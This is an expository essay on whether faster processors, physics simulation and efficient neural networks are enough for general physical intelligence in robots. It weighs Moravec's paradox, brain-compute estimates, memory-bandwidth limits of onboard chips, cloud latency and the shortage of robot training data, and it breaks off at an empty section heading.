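# Whether computing power and efficient deep learning are enough for general intelligence in the physical world

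## What the claim says and what would make it true

A machine has general physical intelligence if it can use a body to do most of the physical tasks an ordinary adult can do or quickly learn, in places nobody has prepared for it. No robot has this ability yet. One proposal is to achieve it with faster processors, software that simulates physics in real time, and efficient neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples or practice instead of following rules written by an engineer. The strongest version of the proposal is that these will be enough.

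The proposal is attractive because similar ingredients have worked well in software. By September 2026, AI models scored so close to the maximum on some of the hardest mathematics benchmarks that the tests could no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Robots still struggled with chores that a child can do, such as clearing a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. They may need more of what worked for mathematics, or they may lack something that mathematics doesn't require.

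### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the claim has these premises:

1. Processors are fast enough to run a robot's perception and control as events unfold, or soon will be.
2. Software can model the relevant physics at least as fast as it happens.
3. Efficient neural networks can turn that computation into physical skill.
4. Nothing else essential is missing.

If all four hold, machines with general physical intelligence should follow. Few people deny that fast chips and good networks help a robot, but the claim that they are enough is stronger, because it fails if a robot needs even one thing that computing cannot supply. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that nothing else is missing. This premise is most fairly read as meaning that anything else a robot needs either exists already or will come from ordinary engineering once the computing is in place,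 since it is literally false that a robot needs no motors or battery. The dispute is then over particular items, usually physical interaction data, touch and capable hands, transfer to new and long tasks, and reliability.

The claim's most awkward omission is data. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) credits the past decade's progress in AI to deep learning algorithms, powerful new hardware and large datasets. The claim about robots includes only the first two. Omitting data would be harmless for language models, because people had already written the text, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how people move their fingers and how hard they press.

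Some difficulties may also remain however large the network is. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory on machines that act in the physical world, lists constraints that a larger model does not remove by itself. A robot observes only part of its situation, and may have to press on a surface to find out how far it gives. Its mistakes can be permanent, because a chemical spill can't be undone the way a simulation can be restarted from a saved state. And a correct estimate that arrives too late may be useless for control. Faster processors help with lateness. They help less obviously with hidden properties and permanent mistakes, although a supporter of the claim could answer that a good enough network would learn to probe gently and avoid irreversible steps.

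### What counts as general physical intelligence

The definition requires breadth, so a legged robot that outruns a champion sprinter on a track would not meet it. Beating every human at one task is not enough, since a motorcycle can do that too. Making the robot faster would not help, because running is locomotion (moving a body from place to place), and much of what adults do at home and at work is manipulation (handling objects).

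A robot that folds shirts, but only in the laboratory where its makers trained it, comes closer to meeting the definition, because folding cloth is the right sort of skill. Suppose, though, that it folds 95 shirts in 100 on the laboratory table and 40 in 100 on a stranger's bed, a difference that a video of the laboratory table would not show. Only the lower success rate (the share of attempts it completes under stated conditions) bears on the definition, which is about places that nobody has arranged for the robot.

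People have argued more about models that plan well but have no body. Such a model may correctly explain how to pick up a glass but, as the Shanghai team points out, still be unable to estimate the glass's mass, hold it steadily, detect when it starts to slip or adjust its grip. *Physical AI* therefore treats a planner as a component of a complete system, which also acts and corrects itself based on the result.

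The claim is about machines that do physical work, and a planner with no body does none, so it hardly matters here whether obstacle avoidance and motor control count as intelligence or just as robotics. If the subject were intelligence in general, one might object that only learning, planning and reasoning count. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, give a decent reply to that objection, which is that the same argument would also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning. They add that planning itself depends on facts about the machine's body, since a route is feasible only if the machine fits under the door frame and the floor will bear its weight.

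Tan and Jaiswal also propose testing whether a robot can operate successfully for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions. They note that children know far less than a language model, yet get around in the world without anyone having to reboot or redesign them. An adult standard is harder to meet than a child's, and much harder than the Shanghai team's own definition of physical AI, which covers any artificial system that senses physical conditions, acts on them and uses the feedback to pursue an objective. The team counts a neural controller that shapes the magnetic field around the plasma in a fusion machine. Physical AI in that sense already exists, and a system can qualify even if it can do only one job.

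### From camera image to motor command

Consider an arm with seven joints and a gripper, and the task of moving a mug from a table to a sink. A camera records an image, which for the computer is a grid of numbers: at 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each, about 150,000 of them. Sensors in the joints add the arm's present angles, and a typed instruction may come in as well. All this together is the observation, *o*. A neural network passes it through layer after layer of arithmetic, using millions or billions of stored values called weights, and produces a handful of numbers, the action *a*. Here the action might be seven joint angles to aim for and one width for the gripper. Engineers call a network in this role a policy and write

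*a* = π(*o*)

where π stands for the policy. Many policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, in place of one movement at a time. That leaves the network time to work out the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one.

A much simpler program then drives the motors. Many times a second it compares the angle each joint has with the angle it should have, and sets the turning force accordingly. A common rule is

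force = *k*₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − *k*₂ × (speed of the joint)

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that an engineer tunes: the larger the discrepancy, the harder the motor pushes, and the second term damps the motion so that the arm does not overshoot. The arm moves, the mug perhaps shifts a little, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle starts again. Control of this kind, in which fresh sensor readings keep correcting the movement under way, is closed loop. While the policy is working through an action chunk without looking again, the loop is partly open: the joints still correct their angles, but nothing corrects for the mug having moved.

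Any skill the policy has is in its weights, not in code written specifically for mugs. Training sets those weights in one of two main ways.

In imitation learning, a person performs the task by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation), perhaps hundreds of times, while the computer stores each observation with the action the person chose. Training then adjusts the policy's weights to reduce the average squared difference between its action and the person's, (π(*o*) − *a*)², over all the stored pairs. The method is simple but has well-known faults. If half the demonstrations reach round a bottle to the left and half to the right, the action with the smallest average error goes straight into the bottle, so designers often have the network represent several possible actions. Errors also compound, because a slight mistake takes the arm to a position that no demonstrator visited. The policy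 has no similar example to imitate there, so its next mistake tends to be larger.

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with trial and error. An engineer defines a reward, say 1 when the mug is in the sink and 0 otherwise. The policy makes attempts, with some random variation, and training raises the probability of the actions that came before high rewards. Formally, the aim is to maximise the expected value of

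*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ is a number a little below 1, so that a mug in the sink now is worth more than one in the sink later. Most early attempts fail, and on a real robot each failure costs time and possibly crockery. Much of this practice therefore happens in simulation. The policy must then cope with real friction and real camera noise, and it usually does worse than it did in the simulator, a loss that roboticists call the sim-to-real gap.

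Many projects combine the two, using imitation first and reinforcement afterwards. The difference between them matters a lot for the claim about computing power, because a faster chip can produce almost unlimited simulated practice but can't produce another demonstration of a person washing up. The value of that practice depends on how closely the simulator matches the world. The claim includes a premise about modelling physics because simulation is the closest that processors come to producing experience.

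### Three readings of "enough"

People who say that computing power and good networks are enough can mean quite different things by it.

The most ambitious version of the claim is that more processors and larger networks would produce general physical intelligence using current training methods and roughly the current stock of robot data. This version is easy to test. Researchers can hold the data fixed, increase the computation, and measure whether a robot improves in kitchens it has never entered. If its performance levels off well below a human adult's, this version is wrong.

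A more cautious advocate means that computing power and efficient deep learning are enough once somebody has collected the data. This advocate concedes that something essential is missing at present, but treats it as an expense, like the cost of a factory. The question is then how many hours of robot experience are needed, what they would cost, and how much of the data can come from elsewhere. Some of it evidently can. *Physical AI* cites RT-2, a 2023 system whose builders reported that it generalised better when they combined prior training on images and text with robot demonstrations, though robots still had to provide those demonstrations.

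Finally, the claim can mean that computing power is enough indirectly, because it produces better AI and that AI solves the remaining problems. The AI would write more faithful simulators, design better hands, and invent training methods that need less data. Clumsy robots in 2026 are almost no evidence against this version, since it does not imply that present robots should be any good. For the same reason, it is hard to refute unless its defender gives a date. Some of the work would also still have to be done in the physical world, because an AI system that designs a new finger must wait for someone to build it and test it until it wears out. Anyone who holds this view is making a prediction about automated research more than about robots, and has already granted that the other ingredients are essential.

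These readings are easy to confuse in debate. A failed demonstration in someone's home counts against the reading about today's methods, but it is weak evidence about what a hundred times more data would do, and it has little bearing on the indirect reading.

### Moravec's paradox

Most people find it backwards that machines should master mathematics before they can clear a table. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the standard account of this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it is comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others made the same observation in the 1980s, and it is now known as Moravec's paradox.

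Moravec's explanation is that natural selection has had far longer to improve seeing and moving than abstract thought. He wrote of "a billion years of experience" encoded in the sensory and motor parts of the brain. He estimated that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, too recent for selection to have refined it much. The skills that have evolved longest are the hardest to copy, but introspection is a poor guide to how hard that is, because people use these skills without noticing, while proving a theorem feels hard because people are bad at it.

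In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) dated single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and vertebrates to about 550 million, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million, writing to less than 5,000, and expert knowledge to a few hundred. He inferred from these dates that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can move about and react. He also considered the opposite inference, that symbols were the great invention, since everything sped up after them, and that AI researchers may as well start with symbols. He answered that robots built around symbols had performed worse than robots built around sensing and acting.

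The evolutionary argument is suggestive, but it proves less than people often assume. The time evolution took to produce a skill doesn't measure how much computation the skill takes or how hard it is to learn by other means. Recognising faces and voices is ancient too, so by Moravec's reasoning it should have stayed hard for machines, but deep learning has made great progress on both. Enormous numbers of photographs and recordings existed for these problems, and a system could solve them without touching anything. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further. He regards Moravec's paradox as a statement about what AI researchers choose to work on, and thinks it can't predict which problems will prove hard. That seems too dismissive for manipulation, which a great many people have worked on for decades.

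Moravec's paradox is also not an argument against computing power as such. Moravec expected machines to catch up as their hardware improved. Faster processors are the remedy if the evolutionarily old skills consist of a great deal of calculation, but if they consist of stored experience, machines need experience instead. His phrase about a billion years of experience fits the second idea at least as well as the first.

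### Experience as the missing ingredient

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, discussed foundation models, the very large networks behind systems such as GPT-3, in "What Is Missing from Contemporary AI? The World", a 2022 article in the journal *Intelligent Computing*. He argued that these models are limited in what they have learned and what they can do because they have no body. In his view, they lack experience of the world, and more processing power would not by itself provide it. His argument directly contradicts the claim that computing power and efficient deep learning are all that general intelligence in the physical world requires.

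Wooldridge's argument is an effective reply to anyone who expects a language model to become a competent robot just by being made larger. It has less force against the more cautious reading of the claim. A network trained on thousands of hours of robots handling objects is no longer disembodied in Wooldridge's sense, and one could accept his whole argument and conclude only that this kind of data needs to be collected.

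Paolo and colleagues dispute the belief that scaling up data and computation could lead to general intelligence, partly because present networks stop changing in response to what happens to them once training ends. In their view, an agent has to learn continuously from its own interactions. They cite a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein put two kittens in a carousel. One kitten moved the apparatus and the other could only watch. Both received the same visual input, but only the active kitten developed normal vision. This result may not carry over to artificial networks, which start in a different state from a kitten's brain and can be trained on more images than any animal sees in its life. The Shanghai team is more guarded. It accepts that models trained on text, images and video learn useful regularities about the physical world, but regards it as unresolved whether those regularities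 support reliable action when objects and conditions change.

### Brooks and the robots without a central model

The sceptical view is older than deep learning. According to *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991), Alan Turing thought by 1948 that a machine's learning of languages would depend "too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". He recommended games and cryptanalysis because they need little contact with the outside world. Brooks says AI began with problems that suited the computers of the day, and researchers later mistook this practical choice for a principle.

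The early mobile robots partly support his view. Shakey at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, the CART at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse all sensed their surroundings, built an internal model of them, planned a route inside the model and then moved. Their computers sat off the robot, so their builders could use the largest machines available. The robots worked in mostly static, specially arranged surroundings, but Brooks still describes them as excruciatingly slow. Perception and model-building took most of the computing time, and planning took very little. It is fair to say that a modern chip would fix the slowness, but it would not have stopped shadows that moved with the sun from confusing the CART's estimate of where it was.

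Brooks's remedy was to drop the central model. "The world is its own best model," he wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, because it is always up to date and contains every detail, though the robot must sense it well and often enough. His group at MIT built robots in layers, each connecting sensors directly to motors, with higher layers able to override lower ones. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, showed how little computation this took. They avoided obstacles, wandered and chased moving things, using a control program that fitted entirely on a single chip of 256 logic gates and could run at a few hundred cycles a second.

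Herbert, a more ambitious machine with 24 slow 8-bit processors, roamed offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its behaviours did not send messages to each other. The part that found cans only drove the robot until the arm faced one. The arm started to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. As a result, Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

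Critics thought Brooks opposed all internal models. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his correction that he rejected the traditional schemes of representation and explicit goals inside the machine, but had always allowed partial models of the world. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, raises a more basic objection. It argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a foundation for AI research, and that software environments such as operating systems are a cheaper place to study complete agents. The success of software models since then supports that reply as advice on how to study intelligence, but does not settle how a machine learns physical tasks such as clearing a table.

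Brooks's robots show that some competent behaviour needs almost no computing and no detailed model of physics. This suggests that some tasks need less computing than the claim implies, but it does not refute the claim that computing is enough. *Intelligence Without Reason* raises a stronger objection. It argues that a robot's intelligence comes not only from its computer but also from how its sensors transform signals and how its body interacts with the world. If that is right, a capable robot depends partly on its mechanical design, and more computing power cannot make up for a lack of it.

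The record of these robots is narrow, as Brooks acknowledged. In 1990 he listed as unsolved how to get more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate, and how to automate the construction of behaviours. Engineers had built each of Herbert's reflexes by hand. Deep learning addresses the second problem because training builds the connection from sensors to motors without anyone designing each reflex, provided there is something to train on.

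## Whether processors are fast enough

"Fast enough" can refer to three amounts of computing. The first is the total number of FLOP needed to train a policy, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on two decimal numbers. The second is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) needed to run the trained policy while the robot works. The third is the amount of computing a robot can do on its own onboard computer, which is limited by how much its battery can power and its casing can cool.

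Training a network can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, mentions an image classifier, ResNet-152, that takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. But training can happen once, in a large building, for every robot of a given type. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, expected factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, to work through large training sets and distil the results into programs for robots with modest processors. The premise about speed concerns the processors in the robots, so it could be true even if nobody had worked out how to train the programs they would run.

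### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec wanted to know how fast a computer must be to match a human brain. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it fairly well and robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image. Moravec reckoned that the retina handles about ten such images a second, and that a vision program spends about 100 computer instructions on each edge or movement it detects. Matching the retina therefore takes

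1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that ratio gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Scaling by volume is the weakest step. Moravec's chapter gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neuron count would lower the estimate to 10¹². In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate that used neuron counts and came to 10¹³. There is also no strong reason to think that a cubic centimetre of brain computes as much as a cubic centimetre of retina.

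In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. That fraction seems hard to check. If it were a thousandth, the same match would imply 3 × 10¹⁵ instructions per second for a whole brain.

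### Carlsmith's range

In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does. He did this work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts.

Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates built up from the brain's mechanisms. A simple version multiplies the number of synapses (the connections between neurons) by how often each one receives a signal and by the arithmetic needed to imitate its response. With 10¹⁴ synapses, one signal a second at each, and between 1 and 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He finds it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough.

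Carlsmith gives less weight to Moravec's method, which starts from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate and scales up. Nobody is certain of everything the visual cortex does, and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher estimates, though he regards them as weak evidence.

Physics limits how many operations a brain can perform. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain that uses 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, and if every useful operation erases at least one bit, it can't perform more operations than that. Carlsmith thinks the computing power needed to match the brain is unlikely to exceed limits of this kind, although he does not consider the argument conclusive. He also mentions a fourth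 method, based on how much information moves around the brain, but does not vet its results.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain at tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times as much, at under 10 per cent. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

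### A robot's computer beside the brain

NVIDIA sells a computer for humanoid robots called Jetson AGX Thor. The company lists its peak speed as 2,070 trillion operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, and its memory as 128 gigabytes, which the chip can read at 273 gigabytes a second. According to the company's announcement, it draws up to 130 watts. By these figures, a robot can already carry a computer with a peak speed twice Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ and twenty times Moravec's 10¹⁴.

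The advertised peak is flattering because it applies only to four-bit numbers, which can take just 16 values, and assumes that many of the network's weights are zero in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. With eight-bit numbers the peak falls to 1,035 trillion operations per second, according to Peridio's *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor*. *Vision-Language-Action Models Arrive*, in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, gives roughly 517 trillion for eight-bit whole numbers. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) models robot policies at 16 bits, and its figures for Thor imply about 400 trillion. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* gives adding two ten-digit numbers as an example of one instruction, which is more work than any four-bit operation.

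Even so, at 16 bits Thor runs at four times Moravec's figure and a little under half of Carlsmith's. Both differences are within the uncertainty of the estimates. Earlier machines had also reached this nominal parity. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a V100, a chip costing about $10,000, reached about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached 4 × 10¹⁷, above the top of his plausible range.

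### What parity does and doesn't imply

Computers have matched the middle estimates of the brain's computing power without producing a robot that can do a person's chores. The estimates may be too low, which Carlsmith's own probabilities allow. Another possible explanation is that peak arithmetic speed is the wrong measure, since a processor also has to fetch the numbers it works on. The remaining explanation is that the hardware is adequate but nobody has the right weights to run on it. If the estimates are about right, robots must be held back by slow data access, the lack of the right weights, or both, rather than by raw arithmetic speed.

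Running speed doesn't measure what a network has learned. A policy with random weights would run exactly as fast as the trained version, but its arm movements would be useless.

Tasks without time pressure help separate speed from skill. A plate stays where it is while the robot computes, so a policy that was merely slow would still clear the table, only late. Yet robots do fail at clearing tables in kitchens they have not seen, and a faster chip running the same weights would not prevent most of these failures. A slow chip can still limit skill, because a network that has to answer in a twentieth of a second can't be arbitrarily large, and small networks may be unable to absorb enough training. The company Generalist AI has reported a size threshold of this kind for its GEN-0 models.

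Moravec expected results from the hardware to take time. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines running 100 trillion instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence in 2050.

### Why memory often sets the limit

The weights of a policy sit in memory, and the processor must bring them to its arithmetic circuits before it can use them. Memory bandwidth is the amount it can bring per second. Suppose a policy has 7 billion weights and each takes up one byte. Every pass through the network uses all the weights, so the processor has to read 7 gigabytes, and at Thor's 273 gigabytes a second that takes

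7 ÷ 273 ≈ 0.026 seconds, or 26 milliseconds.

Thor therefore can't complete more than about 39 passes a second. If each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, a pass requires 14 billion operations, which Thor could finish in about 14 millionths of a second at its peak eight-bit speed. Its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Doubling their speed wouldn't raise the limit, but storing each weight in half a byte would double it to 78 passes a second.

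The imbalance is less extreme when a policy looks at a picture, because the software cuts the image into several hundred patches and the processor can apply each weight to all of them after reading it once. Jiang and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, capture both cases in one rule. For every step of the network,

time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes ÷ bytes per second).

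Whether arithmetic or reading data takes longer depends on how many operations the network performs per byte it reads. By the team's figures, arithmetic becomes the limit at almost 1,500 operations per byte on Thor and about 220 on a B100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip.

The team applied this rule to π0, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network for images and text extended to also output movements. Its language part performs 543 operations per byte, enough to keep a B100's arithmetic units busy but not Thor's. The part that generates movements performs only 54, so memory limits its speed on every chip the team considered.

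On Thor, π0 takes 53 milliseconds to turn images into movement, so it can run 19 times a second. The part that generates movements takes 26 milliseconds, longer than the 20 milliseconds for the language part, even though it has only 300 million weights and the language part has 2 billion. It takes longer because it refines its answer in ten rounds and reads its weights from memory again in each round. At two bytes per weight, it reads 6 gigabytes in total, which takes about 22 of the 26 milliseconds.

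The B100 runs the whole π0 policy in 3.2 milliseconds, about 17 times as fast as Thor. That is much more than arithmetic alone would explain, since the B100 has about four times Thor's 16-bit arithmetic speed but 30 times its memory bandwidth.

All these figures are calculated best cases. When Jiang and colleagues tested their predictions on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, a carefully tuned program reached 73 to 83 per cent of the predicted speed. Semiconductor Engineering reduces the predicted speed for Thor by a similar proportion and arrives at 62 to 70 milliseconds.

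Whether that is fast enough depends on the policy. Jiang and colleagues call 10 passes a second acceptable and 100 high performance, because ordinary cameras deliver 24 to 60 frames a second. By the lower standard, a robot can run π0 on board today, but not a much larger network. A version with 9.1 billion weights would run 3.9 times a second on Thor, and one with 16.7 billion would run 2.1 times. A version with 81 billion doesn't fit in Thor's memory, though a B100 could run it 9.6 times a second.

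Memory also takes a lot of computation. π0 responds only to what its cameras show at the moment. If it also processed the images from the previous 1,000 moments, Thor would slow to 1.3 passes a second. At ten moments a second, those images would cover only 100 seconds, which is not long enough for a robot tidying a kitchen to remember which cupboards it has already opened.

Action chunks and other designs can hide some of this delay, but they don't fix the underlying shortage, according to *Enabling the Robotic Revolution* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The paper analysed π0 and two NVIDIA models, GR00T N1.6 and DreamZero, on modern hardware. It concluded that smooth, responsive dexterity in a humanoid requires substantially more arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and power efficiency than current systems provide. NVIDIA sells the hardware this finding calls for, but anyone can easily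 repeat at least the bandwidth calculation.

### Batteries and heat

A processor turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so a robot with a Thor processor may have to get rid of 130 watts of heat from a body that its motors also heat. Semiconductor Engineering points out that many small machines allow only 10 or 20 watts for their main processor, and that a delivery robot or a drone typically can't cool a 120-watt one.

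Thor's effect on battery life depends on what else the robot powers. A wheeled robot with a one-kilowatt-hour battery, whose motors and sensors average 70 watts, runs for about 14 hours without Thor and 5 with it. On a humanoid whose body draws 370 watts, the same computer shortens the working time from 2.7 hours to 2. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) measured the software that a mobile robot needs to navigate and handle objects, and found that smaller onboard processors could not run all of it, while larger ones drained the battery several hours faster.

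The brain uses 20 watts and Thor uses 130, but their relative efficiency depends on how much computing the brain does. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it gets about six times as many operations out of each joule as Thor does at its eight-bit peak. At 10¹⁷ the brain's advantage is about 600-fold, and at 10¹³ Thor is more efficient. An online essay, *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, attributes much of the brain's odd architecture to the need to save energy and fit through a birth canal, and infers that a machine free of those limits could look very different. That argument is good for data centres but weaker for robots, which also have to carry their energy supply and are limited in size.

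Brains also avoid the bandwidth problem, because they store what they have learned in the same tissue that does the computing. Moravec put human memory at about 100 trillion bytes, one for each synapse. Thor has room for about a thousandth of that, and reading all 100 trillion bytes once at 273 gigabytes a second would take about six minutes. Neuromorphic chips try to copy the brain's arrangement by keeping memory next to the arithmetic, and many use artificial neurons that send brief pulses (spikes) and do little in between. In principle this saves a lot of power when not much is changing in front of the robot. *Algorithm-Hardware Codesign for Real-Time Robotics*, from the University of Minnesota, describes running spiking networks on reconfigurable chips intended for robots with limited resources. But π0 and its relatives aren't spiking networks, so their developers would have to convert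 them or train replacements before such hardware could help.

### Running the policy in the cloud

A robot doesn't need to carry its computer. Shakey, a research robot of the 1960s, used a separate computer, and in October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering a service that controls customers' robots over the internet. Customers upload demonstrations and adapt one of the company's models to their own robot, and the company's servers then compute the robot's movements. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows robots in Japan, Switzerland and the United States, most of them using the remote service. The company acknowledges that some deployments had trouble with network connectivity.

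Jiang and colleagues calculated how much delay is added by running a model farther from the robot. The table gives their figures for π0, and the last column adds how far a mug moving at half a metre a second would slide between the camera capturing it and the robot receiving its instructions.

| Computer and connection | Delay | Passes per second | Movement of the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor, on the robot | 53 ms | 19 | 2.6 cm |
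| B100 nearby, WiFi 7 | 8 ms | 120 | 0.4 cm |
| B100 nearby, 5G | 28 ms | 36 | 1.4 cm |
| B100 nearby, 4G | 73 ms | 14 | 3.7 cm |
| B100 in a well-connected data centre, by cable | 23 ms | 43 | 1.2 cm |
| B100 in a distant data centre, over 4G | 273 ms | 4 | 13.7 cm |

With a decent connection, sending images to a server is faster than computing on the robot. Running the language part on a server and the part that generates movements on the robot is usually worse than running both in one place, because the server must send back so much intermediate data. A robot can also send new images before the previous answer arrives. Over the slow 4G connection, this raises the rate from about 4 answers a second to about 50, but each answer is still based on an image more than a quarter of a second old.

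The calculations assume a steady connection. A link that is fast on average may still drop out for two seconds while the robot is pouring hot water. A robot arm above a table can freeze until the signal returns, but a walking robot that freezes may fall over, so at least balance and emergency behaviour have to run on board. General physical intelligence also has to work in places that nobody has prepared, including cellars with no signal.

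Cloud computing therefore raises the limit that processors set on a policy's size, but doesn't remove it. A policy the size of π0 can run on the robot itself. Where the connection is good, a policy thirty times larger can run remotely, at about the lowest rate that Jiang and colleagues accept. Nobody can yet run that larger policy on a battery-powered robot that has to work without a connection.

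### Whether robotics is short of training compute

Robot makers use far less computing power than they could get, which suggests that a shortage of it is not holding robots back. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimated the training compute of 26 models tested on real manipulation tasks. The largest typically used about 1 per cent as much as the largest AI models in other fields.

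That 1 per cent comes from comparing two fitted trend lines in August 2025, and individual models were further behind. Epoch AI estimates 6 × 10²² FLOP for π0.5, the successor to π0, 6 × 10²³ for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a language model of the same year. Grok 4's figure is roughly 900 times that of GR00T N1.5 and 8,000 times that of π0.5.

Even these totals make robot training look bigger than it is. Epoch AI counts all the computing that went into any weights that affect the robot's actions, including earlier training on text and pictures. The largest training effort it found specifically for robots used about 10²³ FLOP, partly on simulated and generated data. The survey stops in mid-2025 and leaves out many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, for lack of information, but these omissions could hardly account for a gap this wide.

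Several organisations that build strong manipulation systems also train far larger models of other kinds, so Epoch AI doubts that access to chips is limiting their robotics work. It suspects the constraint is a shortage of robot data, and perhaps limits in robot hardware. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the compute estimates, because it comes from correspondence with robotics experts and from public commentary.

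A rough calculation supports the suspicion. Suppose a company has 10,000 hours of robot recordings, takes ten observations from each second, and feeds them to a policy of π0's size, which turns each observation into about 800 pieces of image and text, or about 3 × 10¹¹ pieces in total. Training takes about six operations per weight for each piece, so one pass through the collection takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The computation used to train Grok 4 would be enough for 100,000 such passes. The company could use more computation by enlarging the network or repeating the recordings, but it would still have only 10,000 hours of experience to learn from.

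Language models help robotics up to a point. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that a general chat model with no robotics training can sometimes walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze or move a plate from a counter to a stove, but that such models can't control a humanoid without a policy trained beforehand. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes the link between language models and robotics as weak. Robot makers mostly scale up their own models on their own data, and the small vision-language models they build on already recognise objects and parse commands well enough.

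The best argument that compute is the main constraint is that developers can turn it into data. Epoch AI's totals leave out the compute used to run simulations and generate training examples, which can exceed the compute used for training itself. The largest of NVIDIA's Cosmos models, which generate video for training robots, took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twenty times as much as the first GR00T model that learned from Cosmos data. If what robots learn from simulated and generated data transfers well to real kitchens, robot makers will have a use for every chip they can buy. Epoch AI expects that unused compute could speed up progress once data and hardware constraints ease.

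People who build these systems disagree about which shortage matters most. *Compute Is Destiny* (humanoid.guide, 2026) reports an exchange on this at a conference in Paris in July 2026. Eiso Kant of the AI company Poolside said that computing power limits what models can do, and that data centres and energy limit computing power. Ali Agha of Field AI, which makes models for robots on construction sites, replied that robotics has no internet-sized store of data and never will. He does not expect more data of any kind to be enough by itself. He hopes instead for networks with physics built into their structure, which would need fewer examples because they would start with some knowledge of how objects behave. Field AI has a commercial interest in that answer, since it regards its architecture as its advantage over competitors.

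## What efficient neural architectures contribute

Agha hopes for networks that are efficient in the sense of needing fewer examples to learn a skill. Engineers also call a network efficient if it performs fewer operations for each decision, or if it performs as well as a larger network despite having fewer weights. A design can be more efficient in one of these senses and much less efficient in another, though people often conflate them.

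In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an image-and-text model with 552 billion weights, to a small network that outputs robot movements. On one group of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark, the combined model succeeded in 87.8 per cent of attempts after 10 demonstrations per task. A version with a 2-billion-weight model in place of DeepSeek's succeeded in 85.6 per cent after 50 demonstrations per task. The larger model therefore needed a fifth as many demonstrations, but it had 276 times as many weights. In a kitchen simulator, it took 216 milliseconds to work out its next movements, compared with 115 for the smaller one, though it used four data-centre chips instead of one. The delay was this short partly because DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, which contains many sub-networks and sends each piece of input through only a few of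 them. The team also used only the first 20 of its 40 layers.

A policy that runs cheaply may still learn slowly, and only faster learning would ease the shortage of robot data.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

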